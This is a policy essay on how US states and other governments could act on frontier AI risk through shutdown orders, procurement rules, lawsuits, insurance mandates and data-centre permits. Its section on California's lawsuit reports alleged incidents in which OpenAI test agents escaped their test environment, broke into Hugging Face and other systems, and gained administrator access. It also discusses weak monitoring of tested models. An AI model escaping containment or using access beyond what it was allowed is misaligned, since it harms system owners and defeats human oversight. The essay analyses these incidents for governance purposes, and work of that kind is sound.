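A mistaken order could do serious harm. If a company earns $55 million a day from a model, a three-day shutdown costs it $165 million in sales, and hospitals or banks that depend on the model may have no substitute ready. The company may not recover that money from the state, since American courts rejected most claims for compensation over pandemic closures. The rule on least restrictive measures should prevent some of this damage. For example, officials could first cut agents off from the internet and leave the ordinary chatbot running.

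Court review is a weaker protection than it looks, because a judge who receives the case overnight will probably hesitate to overrule officials who warn of mass death, particularly if the evidence is technical and secret. The law could require a hearing within a few days and make the order expire unless the state proves its case there. This would also help prevent political misuse, which is a reasonable worry when governors run for president.

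The state also lacks people who can judge such evidence. The Office of Emergency Services has experience organising evacuations, but much less experience deciding whether a model is deceiving its developer. Such expertise is expensive, and the think tank IFP has recommended at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation alone. Under the November plan, California would rely heavily on outside evaluators who already knew the model. That is probably good enough if a model is visibly attacking computers, but much less reassuring if officials have to predict what a model will do next month.

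Fear of a shutdown might also make companies slower to report incidents. Under the report's proposal, the developer would have the first chance to contain the problem, so a company that reports early and acts would have little reason to expect an order. The Legislature could strengthen that incentive by penalizing late reports more heavily than the incident itself.

Interference with the armed forces is harder to avoid. California would have to exempt federal operations, and it would also have to give way if the president used the Defense Production Act, a federal law on essential supplies, to require the company to keep providing the model. Defence agencies often use separate copies on their own secure systems, so a state order could stop the commercial service and leave those copies running. If the danger came from a flaw in the model itself, the exempt copies would still be dangerous,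 and the state could do little except warn the federal government.

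## Procurement and the government's own use of AI

A state that has no power to shut down a model can still refuse to buy it. The state doesn't need evidence of imminent danger to do so, and it usually doesn't need a new statute, because every government must already have some way to choose its suppliers. Procurement, the buying of goods and services by a government, is also the power over AI that courts are least likely to take away from a state.

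### The state as a customer

The dormant Commerce Clause restricts states as regulators, but under the market participant rule, courts treat a state that buys or sells in a market much like a private business. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the Supreme Court let South Dakota's state-owned cement plant serve the state's residents first during a shortage. A law ordering private plants to do the same would have plainly discriminated against other states. By the same reasoning, California could choose to buy AI only from companies with an office in the state.

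A similar rule protects state contracts from preemption. In the Boston Harbor case, *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders* (1993), a Massachusetts public authority required contractors on its harbour cleanup to accept an agreement with trade unions that ruled out strikes during the project. Non-union builders argued that federal labour law barred a state from imposing such terms. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the authority was trying to finish its own project on time, as a private owner might.

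*Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) shows the limit of this protection. A Wisconsin law imposed a three-year ban on state purchases from any company that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. The Court struck down the law, again unanimously. Wisconsin was using its purchases to punish conduct unrelated to the products it was buying or their quality, and a federal statute already provided penalties for that conduct.

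California could therefore insist that a chatbot it buys pass tests for resistance to cyberattacks. A contract that made the supplier test every model it trains, including those it never sells to the state, would look much more like regulation. The Wisconsin rule in *Gould* failed because it interfered with a federal scheme, so the case would be a bigger obstacle to such a contract if Congress passed a law on frontier developers.

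The market participant rule doesn't exempt a state from the rest of the Constitution. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas rubbish collector claimed that he had lost his county contract for criticising the county, and the Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation. A state that dropped an AI company over its chief executive's politics could lose on that ground. The Court also struck down a state purchasing rule in 2000, the Massachusetts law on Burma.

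The federal government has shown little interest in taking away states' power to set terms for the AI they buy, and both the FRONTIER Act and the White House framework would leave that power in place. Using it still carries some risk to a state's federal funding. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) warned that California's new purchasing requirements might be challenged as "onerous", the test in the presidential order on broadband money.

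### Risk screening in New South Wales

The first step in a purchase is to work out what could go wrong with the intended use. In New South Wales, agencies do this with the AI Assessment Framework, a spreadsheet of questions. Every state agency must use it when designing, buying or using a system with an AI component (Digital NSW, *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework*, 2024). Under a new policy that took effect in July 2026, agencies must now register all their uses of AI and appoint an official to oversee compliance (Gliddon, *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*, 2026). The policy is not mandatory for local councils, universities or suppliers.

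New South Wales replaced the first version of its AI risk assessment partly because staff didn't have time for it. That version took 40 hours or more and asked agencies to rate their own risk, as Daniel Ward of the state's Office for AI explained in Digital NSW's *AI for public servants*. The new version takes about 15 minutes. Staff answer 16 questions, and built-in logic produces the rating.

CSIRO's *Building trust in government AI* describes how the scoring works. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, helped the state to redesign the framework. The method separates intrinsic risks, which exist whether a person or a computer does the task, from design risks, which depend on how the agency builds and runs the system. Four layers of logic then check the answers:

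1. One layer looks for intrinsic dangers, such as irreversible harm, and treats them as high risk by default.
2. Another looks for dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no way for people to correct a mistake.
3. A safety net catches high risks that the first two may have missed.
4. A cumulative score provides a separate rating, and a mismatch with the other layers identifies unusual cases.

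The developers tested this logic on more than 2,400 uses of AI, but they had only 20 reference cases to check the ratings against. The test is therefore better evidence of the framework's consistency than of its accuracy.

An agency must refer any system rated high or critical to the AI Review Committee, a group of independent experts and public servants. Before the redesign, agencies had to refer systems that rated mid-range or higher after safeguards were applied, according to the NSW Department of Customer Service's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024). Agencies now rate systems before applying safeguards, so they can't avoid review merely by promising to manage the risk. It isn't clear whether more or fewer systems now reach the committee.

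New South Wales also influenced national policy. In 2024 the Commonwealth, states and territories agreed on a national framework for the assurance of AI in government. It was based on the safeguards New South Wales already used, according to the NSW Government's *New AI framework upholds safe use of transformative technology*. The framework sets common principles and covers procurement, but it is not a statute. Each government applies it through its own rules, and New South Wales has not made the procurement part mandatory.

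### A housing chatbot

Suppose a state housing agency wants to buy a chatbot built on a frontier model. The chatbot would answer tenants' questions about rent assistance, collect their payslips and medical letters, and fill in their applications. Staff would make every decision. The table lists the ten kinds of risk in CSIRO's description, starting with the three intrinsic ones, with an estimate of how each would affect the rating.

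| Kind of risk | The housing chatbot | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and field | Helps people get housing support | Raises it |
| Irreversible harm | Wrong advice could cost someone a home | Raises it |
| People affected | Many are poor, ill or disabled | Raises it |
| Autonomy and human override | Fills in forms, but staff can correct them | Lowers it |
| Sensitivity of data | Income and medical records | Raises it |
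| Redress | Tenants can appeal, if they realise the advice was wrong | Lowers it slightly |
| Maturity | New to the agency | Raises it |
| Control and transparency | The supplier controls the model | Raises it |
| Security and setting | Open to the public, on outside servers | Raises it |
| Directness of decisions | Advises and does not decide | Lowers it |

The rating would almost certainly be high. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* rates a similar example, a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services, as high because of the personal information it could collect and its influence on the advice people receive. The agency would have to complete a privacy assessment, arrange cyber security and legal reviews, make the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities, and send the case to the committee.

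If the agency later let the chatbot reject incomplete applications, it would have to repeat the assessment. Digital NSW requires this when features, datasets, purposes or the context of decisions change. The list doesn't include new versions of the underlying model, although suppliers often replace a model without changing the product's name or price.

None of the ten headings covers what other people could do with the model. An agency could answer every question correctly and still buy a chatbot whose underlying model can help a novice make a pathogen, because the assessment concerns only the chatbot's use in rent assistance. This narrow scope makes sense for an agency protecting its tenants, but the screening does little about catastrophic risk.

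Screening can also fail because a system never goes through it. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) examined ten agencies with significant or promising uses of AI. Of 15 projects, 13 had been through the framework, and the other two had started before it existed. But four of the ten agencies kept registers of only the AI they had assessed under the framework, so nobody could use those registers to find a system that had skipped assessment. An earlier audit had found 357 AI tools across 21 large agencies, according to iTnews' *NSW auditor*.

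Agencies can also acquire AI without buying anything new. The auditors noted that suppliers are adding AI to office software and cloud services that agencies already use. If an update adds a chatbot to the housing agency's email program, there is no purchase to trigger an assessment.

Some harmful systems fall outside the rules because they are not AI. The 2026 policy excludes ordinary automation that follows fixed rules. In 2021 the state's Ombudsman reported that Revenue NSW had used such automation to take unpaid fines from people's bank accounts, including those of vulnerable people, and had probably acted unlawfully. Bello y Villarino and Wilcock studied 163 automated systems in New South Wales agencies. Of the systems that the state's framework would rate as high risk, three-fifths did not meet the European Union's definition of AI, so a rule using that definition would miss most of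 them.

### Supplier certification in California

After screening the use, the agency has to decide whether it trusts the supplier. Governor Newsom addressed this on 30 March 2026 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). The order gave the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. A company would "attest to and explain" its policies and safeguards against three kinds of misuse:

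- exploiting or distributing illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material;
- using models that display harmful bias, or that lack governance to reduce it; and
- violating civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting and protection from unlawful surveillance.

The order itself created no certification. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) explains that the governor decides whether and how to put the recommendations into state contracts. Even complete recommendations delivered on time would therefore not have changed suppliers' obligations. Catastrophic risk is not among the three subjects Newsom named, though the list is not exhaustive and the departments could suggest others.

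Self-certification tends to fail because the supplier describes its own safeguards and nobody tests them. A company could truthfully certify that it has a policy against bias and still sell a biased hiring tool. Large developers already publish safety plans and risk summaries under SB 53, so California, as a buyer, could also ask for the underlying test results for the exact model being offered. An assessment by an independent verification organization would be even better.

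A separate part of the order comes closer to the problem in *Gould*. It asked the Government Operations Agency how to keep the state from contracting with companies that a court has found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. If a company had leaked its customers' medical records, California would have a good commercial reason not to give it the records of people on public health insurance. Refusing to buy the same company's translation software, which handles no personal data, would look more like punishment. The state should tie each exclusion to the product it is buying and let the company show that it has fixed the problem.

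The order also protects some suppliers from federal decisions. If Washington labels a company a supply-chain risk, California's chief information security officer must review the label. If the officer finds it improper, the two departments will tell agencies how to keep buying from that company. The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* describes this as a way to separate state purchasing from the federal process if needed. Such a review could keep a useful supplier available, but a small state would struggle to repeat the federal security review, especially if the evidence were secret.

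Bloomberg Government's commentary *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026) called procurement faster than legislation and harder to undo than policy. Procurement is faster, since Newsom needed no vote. It is doubtful that it is harder to undo, because a new governor can revoke an executive order in a day, and only contracts the state has already signed would keep their terms.

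### Contract terms

The contract turns the agency's concerns into duties that a court can enforce. For the housing chatbot, four terms would matter most.

First, the supplier should provide test results that cover the version it will install and the agency's intended use. A general score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of whether the chatbot gives correct advice on rent assistance to someone with poor English. The supplier should repeat the tests and tell the agency before changing the model.

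The second is incident notice. The agency could ask the vendor to report within 72 hours anything that affects the safety or reliability of the model the agency uses, including a theft of the weights or the model's escape from a test environment. This would let California partly close SB 53's gap on stolen weights without waiting for the Legislature, and the state could easily defend the requirement as related to the purchase.

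Audit rights let the agency or an outside expert inspect logs, test results and security. These rights often fail when an agency buys from a reseller, which can promise access to its own records but not to the developer's unless its contract with the developer allows it.

The last term should let the agency end the contract without a penalty, take its records in a usable format and have the supplier delete its copies. If tenants' applications exist only in the supplier's own format, the agency can hardly use its right to leave.

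Agencies don't have to draft all this from scratch. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which advises Australian Commonwealth agencies on technology, lists an AI contract template and model clauses among its resources. Newsom's order called for a toolkit on collecting less personal data, including special contract provisions. The main difficulty is getting agencies to use such material. The Audit Office of NSW examined ten agencies and found that only one had considered the specific risks of AI in its procurement. GovTech Review's *IT security governance still lacking for many NSW agencies* reports that, a year earlier, auditors had found many agencies' purchasing practices did not fully include the state's mandatory requirements. Staff who struggle with ordinary purchasing rules are unlikely to negotiate access to a frontier developer's test records.

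### Approval, monitoring and withdrawal

In New South Wales, the agency then decides whether to approve the purchase. It keeps "full decision-making authority" and isn't bound by the committee's advice, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. The outside reviewers' advice can still matter. Brookes reported in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that the committee passed a dozen projects in its first year, and that every one needed changes first. The reviewers would find it harder to stop a project altogether, particularly one that a minister had already announced.

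Projects that cost more than A$5 million also get extra central oversight. But cost is a poor guide to danger. A chatbot on a cheap subscription could advise every tenant in the state, while an expensive system might only sort invoices. Referring high-risk systems regardless of cost partly solves this.

The state's seatbelt cameras are an example of good monitoring. A private company supplies the AI, which scans photographs for drivers who may not be wearing a seatbelt properly. At least three people review a possible offence before the state issues a fine. Transport for NSW wrote privacy requirements into the purchase and the contract, and it deletes images that show no offence. It also runs regular audits, tracks complaints and compares data from several sources. According to the Audit Office, early data suggests that more people are obeying the seatbelt rules. The auditors chose this case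 as an example for others, so it is weak evidence of how the average project is run.

Monitoring an AI agent, which can act by itself, is harder than checking photographs. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) recommends a named owner for each agent, audit logs and a clear route for reporting problems, but agencies don't have to follow it. Four of the 15 projects in the 2026 audit had no cyber risk assessment. An agency that skips this assessment will have trouble noticing when an agent has accessed files it shouldn't.

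The final step, withdrawal, fails mainly because the agency has come to depend on the system. After two years with the chatbot, the housing agency may have closed its telephone line and moved the staff elsewhere. If it then learns that the chatbot gives dangerous advice, switching it off would leave tenants with nobody to ask. The agency should therefore keep a basic manual service and practise using it.

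### Ontario's statute

The New South Wales rules rest on government policy, which a later government could change without a vote in parliament. Ontario's legislature instead passed a statute, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, in November 2024. The Act can require public bodies to tell people when they use AI, set up an accountability framework, manage the risks and have a person oversee the system. It can also ban particular uses. It can cover municipalities, universities, hospitals and school boards, so it is potentially much broader than the New South Wales policy.

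The Act leaves most of the details to regulations, including which bodies and which uses of AI it covers. The province brought the cyber security sections into force in January 2025, but the AI sections were still not in force well into that year. They bind nobody until the government proclaims them and writes the regulations. Since December 2024, ministries and provincial agencies have had to follow a government directive on responsible AI. The directive is a policy, much like the rules in New South Wales, so the statute will add durability only once its AI sections take effect.

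### How much leverage a customer has

A rough calculation shows how little a frontier developer depends on one state government's business. California's state government has about 250,000 employees, not counting its public universities. Buying each of them a chatbot subscription at $30 a month would cost $90 million a year, which is 0.45 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion annually. Losing the contract would hardly change how the company trains its next model.

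The fifty state governments employ roughly 5.5 million people. The same subscription for all of them would cost about $2 billion a year, or 10 percent of that developer's revenue, enough for its chief executive to notice. States already buy cloud services jointly through NASPO ValuePoint, a purchasing cooperative, and could agree on common AI terms. But their spending would reach 10 percent only if every state bought from the same company and every employee needed a subscription.

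Automated services could push the figures up. The Audit Office of NSW found that AI pricing is moving from a fee per user to a charge for the computing power used. Under that pricing, an AI agent that processes applications all night could cost far more than $30 a month. The Audit Office also found that most of the ten agencies did not track their AI costs centrally. Without that information, the government will find it hard to use its total spending as leverage with suppliers.

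States have much more leverage over companies that sell mainly to governments. A supplier of traffic cameras or welfare software may get a large share of its revenue from a few states, and can't easily replace those customers. Its products are also the most likely to wrongly deny someone a benefit or issue an undeserved fine, so procurement works best against harm from particular uses of AI.

State procurement can change larger companies' products too, where the change is cheap. Developers may agree to keep a state's data out of training or give notice before replacing a model, because other business customers want the same. A developer that has written a test report for California can send the same report to Ohio at almost no cost. Ropes & Gray suggests that larger companies may adopt California's requirements in their own contracts, and that smaller ones may use the standards as a credential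 for their products.

Procurement can also keep AI away from systems where a failure would be catastrophic. States and their local governments run dams, water supplies and emergency call centres. An agency can refuse, without anyone else's permission, to connect an AI agent to a dam's controls, even if the supplier says the agent is safe. This protects residents from an accident with the state's own AI system, but not from an attacker who uses a different model to break into the dam's controls.

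A purchase contract gives a state almost no control over how a developer trains its models or uses them internally. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in a test environment, which a state's contract for a finished chatbot would not have covered. Refusing to buy a dangerous model also does not keep it from anyone else, since the developer can still sell it to private customers in the same state. A developer that wants the government's business could offer a special version with the tests and logs the contract requires, and keep selling the ordinary version to everyone else.

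## Lawsuits, insurance and data-centre permits

A contract for a finished chatbot gives a state no control over what the developer does in its own laboratory, but the state can sue over what happens there. It can also use its powers over insurers and over land, water and electricity. States held these powers long before AI and can largely use them without a new AI statute. General laws are also fairly durable. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would preserve state laws that don't single out AI developers.

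### What a plaintiff has to prove

A plaintiff who sues an AI developer for negligence has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and harmed them as a result. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The family would have to show what a careful developer would have done, although the industry has few agreed standards. They would also have to show that the criminal would have failed without the chatbot and that the developer should have foreseen the crime. Much of the evidence would be in the developer's records, which the family would normally see only if the judge let the case go forward.

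Negligence law also leaves out much of the damage a cyberattack can do. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims by Los Angeles businesses that lost customers because of a huge gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. An AI agent that shut down a payment network could similarly cost shops billions of dollars in lost sales without injuring anyone or damaging property.

Under strict product liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a defective product caused the injury. In California a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech and let claims about the app's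 design go ahead.

Plaintiffs usually combine several theories. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, and for unfair competition. Several similar suits are before one court in San Francisco, as a February order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) shows. These claims concern a product already on the market. Strict liability would be a poor fit for an unreleased experimental model that escapes during a test and damages a stranger's computers.

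A state in that situation can also sue for public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. It can ask a judge to order the defendant to remove the danger. Courts disagree about what this law covers. A group of California cities and counties sued lead paint makers under it, and three companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, ruling that nuisance law didn't cover the sale of a lawful product.

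States also have laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, which an attorney general can usually enforce without proving that anyone was injured. An AI case under these laws often involves comparing what a company said about safety with what it did, which is much easier than proving that a safer model would have prevented a particular death.

Florida has used nearly all of these theories at once. On 1 June 2026 it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, with claims of unfair practices, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered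 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its internal testing. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a group of attorneys general wrote to Altman that the company's failure to make its products safe posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States", according to City & State PA (2026). California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

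The state's complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. California alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, yet deliberately removed their safeguards during experiments. The company had assured the public that it strictly controlled such tests. According to the state, OpenAI spent the preceding weeks ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped their test environment, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

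The complaint also alleges that agents attacked databases of software code and foreign government databases containing health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure was higher than any OpenAI had published, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), so the investigation produced information the public would otherwise have lacked.

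California accuses OpenAI of withholding much more. It alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get the rest, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its employees testify.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

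Pusateri's point about other labs may be fair as a complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a weak legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios, even though most of the industry had not adopted them, because a whole industry can be careless. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the testing organisation METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain those models. Even if that is normal practice, a judge might find it inadequate.

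The deception claim looks stronger than the nuisance claim because the state can compare OpenAI's assurances with its testing records. To prove nuisance, the state must show a danger to the community or a considerable number of people, and OpenAI can reply that its agents broke into a limited number of systems and injured nobody. California argues that any computer connected to the internet could be broken into next, and that the possible harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

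The state is seeking civil penalties, the return of money gained through unfair practices, and an injunction. NPR reported that the state also wanted damages, but the complaint's caption lists only penalties and court-ordered remedies. Hugging Face would therefore probably have to bring its own case to recover its losses.

The penalty depends on how the judge counts violations. The maximum is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the state has named two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both, the maximum would be $400,000 in total. But California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. If the judge counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had read false safety claims, the maximum would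 be $2.5 billion per defendant. Penalties under an old consumer law could therefore cost a developer far more than SB 53's fines.

The injunction matters more for safety. It would make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). This would amount to a safety rule for internal development, enforced by a judge. SB 53 contains no such rule. The injunction would bind only OpenAI, though, and only after the state had persuaded the judge. A final judgment could take years, and OpenAI will probably replace the models in the case several times before then.

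The suit is also some evidence that a developer's home state will not always be too lenient. The attorney general sued even though, according to the Los Angeles Times, California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

California and Delaware have additional power over OpenAI because it began as a charity, and attorneys general supervise charities. No state has this power over a developer that has always been a for-profit company. In May 2025, after discussions with both states, OpenAI dropped a plan to move more control from its nonprofit to its business arm, according to WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). The restructuring that the two attorneys general eventually accepted left the nonprofit's safety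 committee with authority to halt a model's release.

### When the loss is larger than the company

The threat of damages makes a company careful only up to the amount it can lose. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, and its testing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that costs the public $1 trillion. The average public loss is $1 billion a year, so a precaution that removes the risk for $200 million a year is worth buying. But the owners can't lose more than $50 billion, so their average loss is only $50 million a year, and the precaution would cost them more than it saves them.

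Criminal charges or personal liability for executives would add some deterrence, but nobody can pay compensation for a million deaths. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes that courts use smaller accidents to punish companies for the catastrophes they risked. A developer whose agent caused $1 million of damage could owe far more if the same failure might easily have killed thousands. This would be useful after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. However, a judge would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, and the U.S. Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Without a change in the law, a developer would still owe little after a near miss that did little damage.

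### Insurers as regulators

Insurance could make a developer pay for a possible catastrophe in advance, through annual premiums. American states license insurers and supervise their policies, prices and finances, which already gives them influence over AI risk. In late 2025, for example, several large insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. The McCarran-Ferguson Act, a 1945 federal statute, stops federal laws that aren't specifically about insurance from overriding state laws on the business of insurance.

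A state would need a new statute to make developers buy insurance, much like the laws that require drivers to insure their cars. Developers would argue that such a law regulates AI companies rather than insurance. If they were right, the 1945 Act might not protect it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would probably not affect such a law, because insurance isn't one of the three areas in which it restricts states.

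*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers could then make developers safer. Suppose a state requires $10 billion of cover for catastrophic harm. An insurer inspects a developer and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of having to pay it all, so the annual premium is $10 million before the insurer's own costs. If the insurer finds that agents can easily escape from the test environment, the estimate might rise to 1 in 200 and the premium to $50 million. Fixing the problem would save the developer $40 million a year. The insurer could also refuse cover until the developer fixed it, pay for safety research, or make the developer bear the first part of any loss.

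Insurance can also make people less careful because somebody else will pay, a problem called moral hazard. Cover reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk more than make up for this carelessness. Trout thinks frontier AI has a lot of room for improvement because the existing incentives are so poor. Developers may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, they are racing for customers, and their founders tend to be overconfident. A company that pays for safety research also bears the full cost, while its competitors share the benefit.

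An ordinary insurance market probably wouldn't achieve this. Trout recommends a mandate that covers catastrophes and leaves routine claims to other policies. The ideal insurer would be a mutual, a single specialist insurer that the developers own jointly. With one insurer, a developer couldn't shop around for the least demanding inspector, and each developer would have a reason to want strict inspections of the others because it would help pay for their accidents. American nuclear operators already own a mutual that inspects their plants. The mandate should also bar pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer could use one to inspect itself. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the idea but did not fund the research.

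Critics doubt that insurers would do this work well. Trout cites Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, law professors who point to cases where insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information.

The bigger difficulty is that AI catastrophes are unlike the losses insurers price well. If a million drivers each have a 1 percent chance a year of a $10,000 crash, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year, and the total will barely change from year to year. If four developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a $10 billion loss, the average cost is $40 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in almost every year, and a single accident would use up 250 years of premiums set at that average. The insurer couldn't tell from ten years without an accident whether each developer's annual risk was 1 in 1,000 or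 1 in 100.

The losses may also be correlated, meaning they happen together. If thousands of businesses use one model, a single flaw could produce claims from all of them on the same day. Developers with similar safeguards could also fail in the same way. An insurer normally pays claims using premiums from customers who had few or no losses, which doesn't work if everyone has large losses at once.

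A state that required AI cover might find no insurers willing to sell it and have to provide some of the money itself. Insurers retreated from a similar risk in California, which required companies that sold home insurance to offer earthquake cover as well. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, most of them restricted or stopped sales of new home policies, and the legislature created a public body, the California Earthquake Authority, to provide earthquake cover instead. If taxpayers ended up covering the largest losses from AI, developers would have less reason to avoid them.

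Even a willing insurer faces a version of the developer's problem, because it can't lose more than the policy limit. It would treat a $10 billion accident and a $1 trillion one as equally bad. An insurance mandate could therefore be quite useful against a large cyberattack, where insurers have some experience and the damage might stay within the limit, but it would be a poor main defence against a pandemic or a permanent loss of human control.

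### The Texas pause on data centres

States control much of what data centres need, and they can use that control quickly. In Texas, where developers have proposed hundreds of data centres, Governor Greg Abbott issued an order on 3 August 2026 requiring a "comprehensive verification and audit" of every data centre seeking to join the state's main electricity grid before any more could move forward, according to *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, had already planned to audit some of them, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026).

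In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. Some news reports later implied that the whole freeze had ended in November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* distinguishes two pauses:

| | Grid connections | Environmental permits |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 3 August 2026 | 21 September 2026 |
| What stopped | ERCOT's first group study of large power users, and approvals to switch on data centres and crypto mines of 75 megawatts or more | State permits for data centres, such as those for air pollution |
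| Position in late November | No public sign that it had ended | Normal review resumed by 16 November |

ERCOT asked companies about tax breaks, electricity, water and effects on neighbours. By 5 November it had answers from 93 percent of 465 projects, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. ERCOT planned to report on 10 December, so the environmental agency started issuing permits again before the public could see the audit's findings.

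The pause delayed less construction than it appeared to, because many of the projects waiting to connect were never likely to be built. There were more than 1,800 of them, with a combined demand of 474 gigawatts, about five times the most electricity the Texas grid has ever supplied at once. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, totalling about 302 gigawatts, from its first group study.

Building also continued at sites that already had power or could generate their own. By September, builders had delivered six of the eight buildings at the Stargate campus for OpenAI in Abilene, according to Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026). Kern also mentions a Chevron power plant that will supply a Microsoft data centre without using the grid. The environmental agency approved some construction permits during its own pause, then suspended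 them after campaigners noticed. The first permit after the pause apparently went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project.

Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The moratorium is not yet in effect because she does not take office until January.

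### Does a pause make AI safer?

A pause might reduce AI risk by slowing the growth of computing power and giving safety research time to catch up. For that to work, the delay has to affect most developers, and somebody has to use the time for safety research. The Texas pause met neither condition well. Four months without new grid connections would not stop a developer from training its next model in an existing data centre, in another state or abroad. A company with all its planned capacity in Texas would fall behind, but its competitors would carry on.

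The pause was Abbott's response to worries about the grid, water and local communities, and an audit may well help with those. It was not designed to make models safer, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for not doing so. But the answers to ERCOT's questions would not show whether a company has excellent safeguards or agents that regularly escape.

Moving construction can even make AI harder to govern. American courts and inspectors cannot reach a data centre in another country unless the company that runs it has a presence in the United States. A site with its own gas plant also escapes some of the state's control over electricity. According to Kern, a 2025 Texas law requires large new users of the grid to accept being cut off in an emergency. But disconnecting a site from the grid does not shut it down if it makes its own power.

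A state could do more for safety by attaching conditions to permits. It could require secure storage of model weights, a contact who answers at any hour, and a tested way to shut down one customer's machines without cutting power to the rest. California's proposed shutdown order would be weakest against servers in Texas, but Texas officials could enforce permit conditions there directly. However, an agency can refuse a permit only for reasons the law allows, and an air-pollution law doesn't cover a model's ability to help with a weapon. The Texas legislature would probably have to authorize agencies to consider such risks, and apply the conditions to whoever rents the computers as well as the company that builds the data centre.

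## Whether one state's rules become national practice

A condition on a Texas permit affects only data centres in Texas, but some state rules change what a company does everywhere. Political scientists call this the "California effect", after that state's influence on cars. For it to occur, the company must be based in the state or unwilling to give up its customers there, and following the state's rule everywhere must be cheaper than operating differently in that state.

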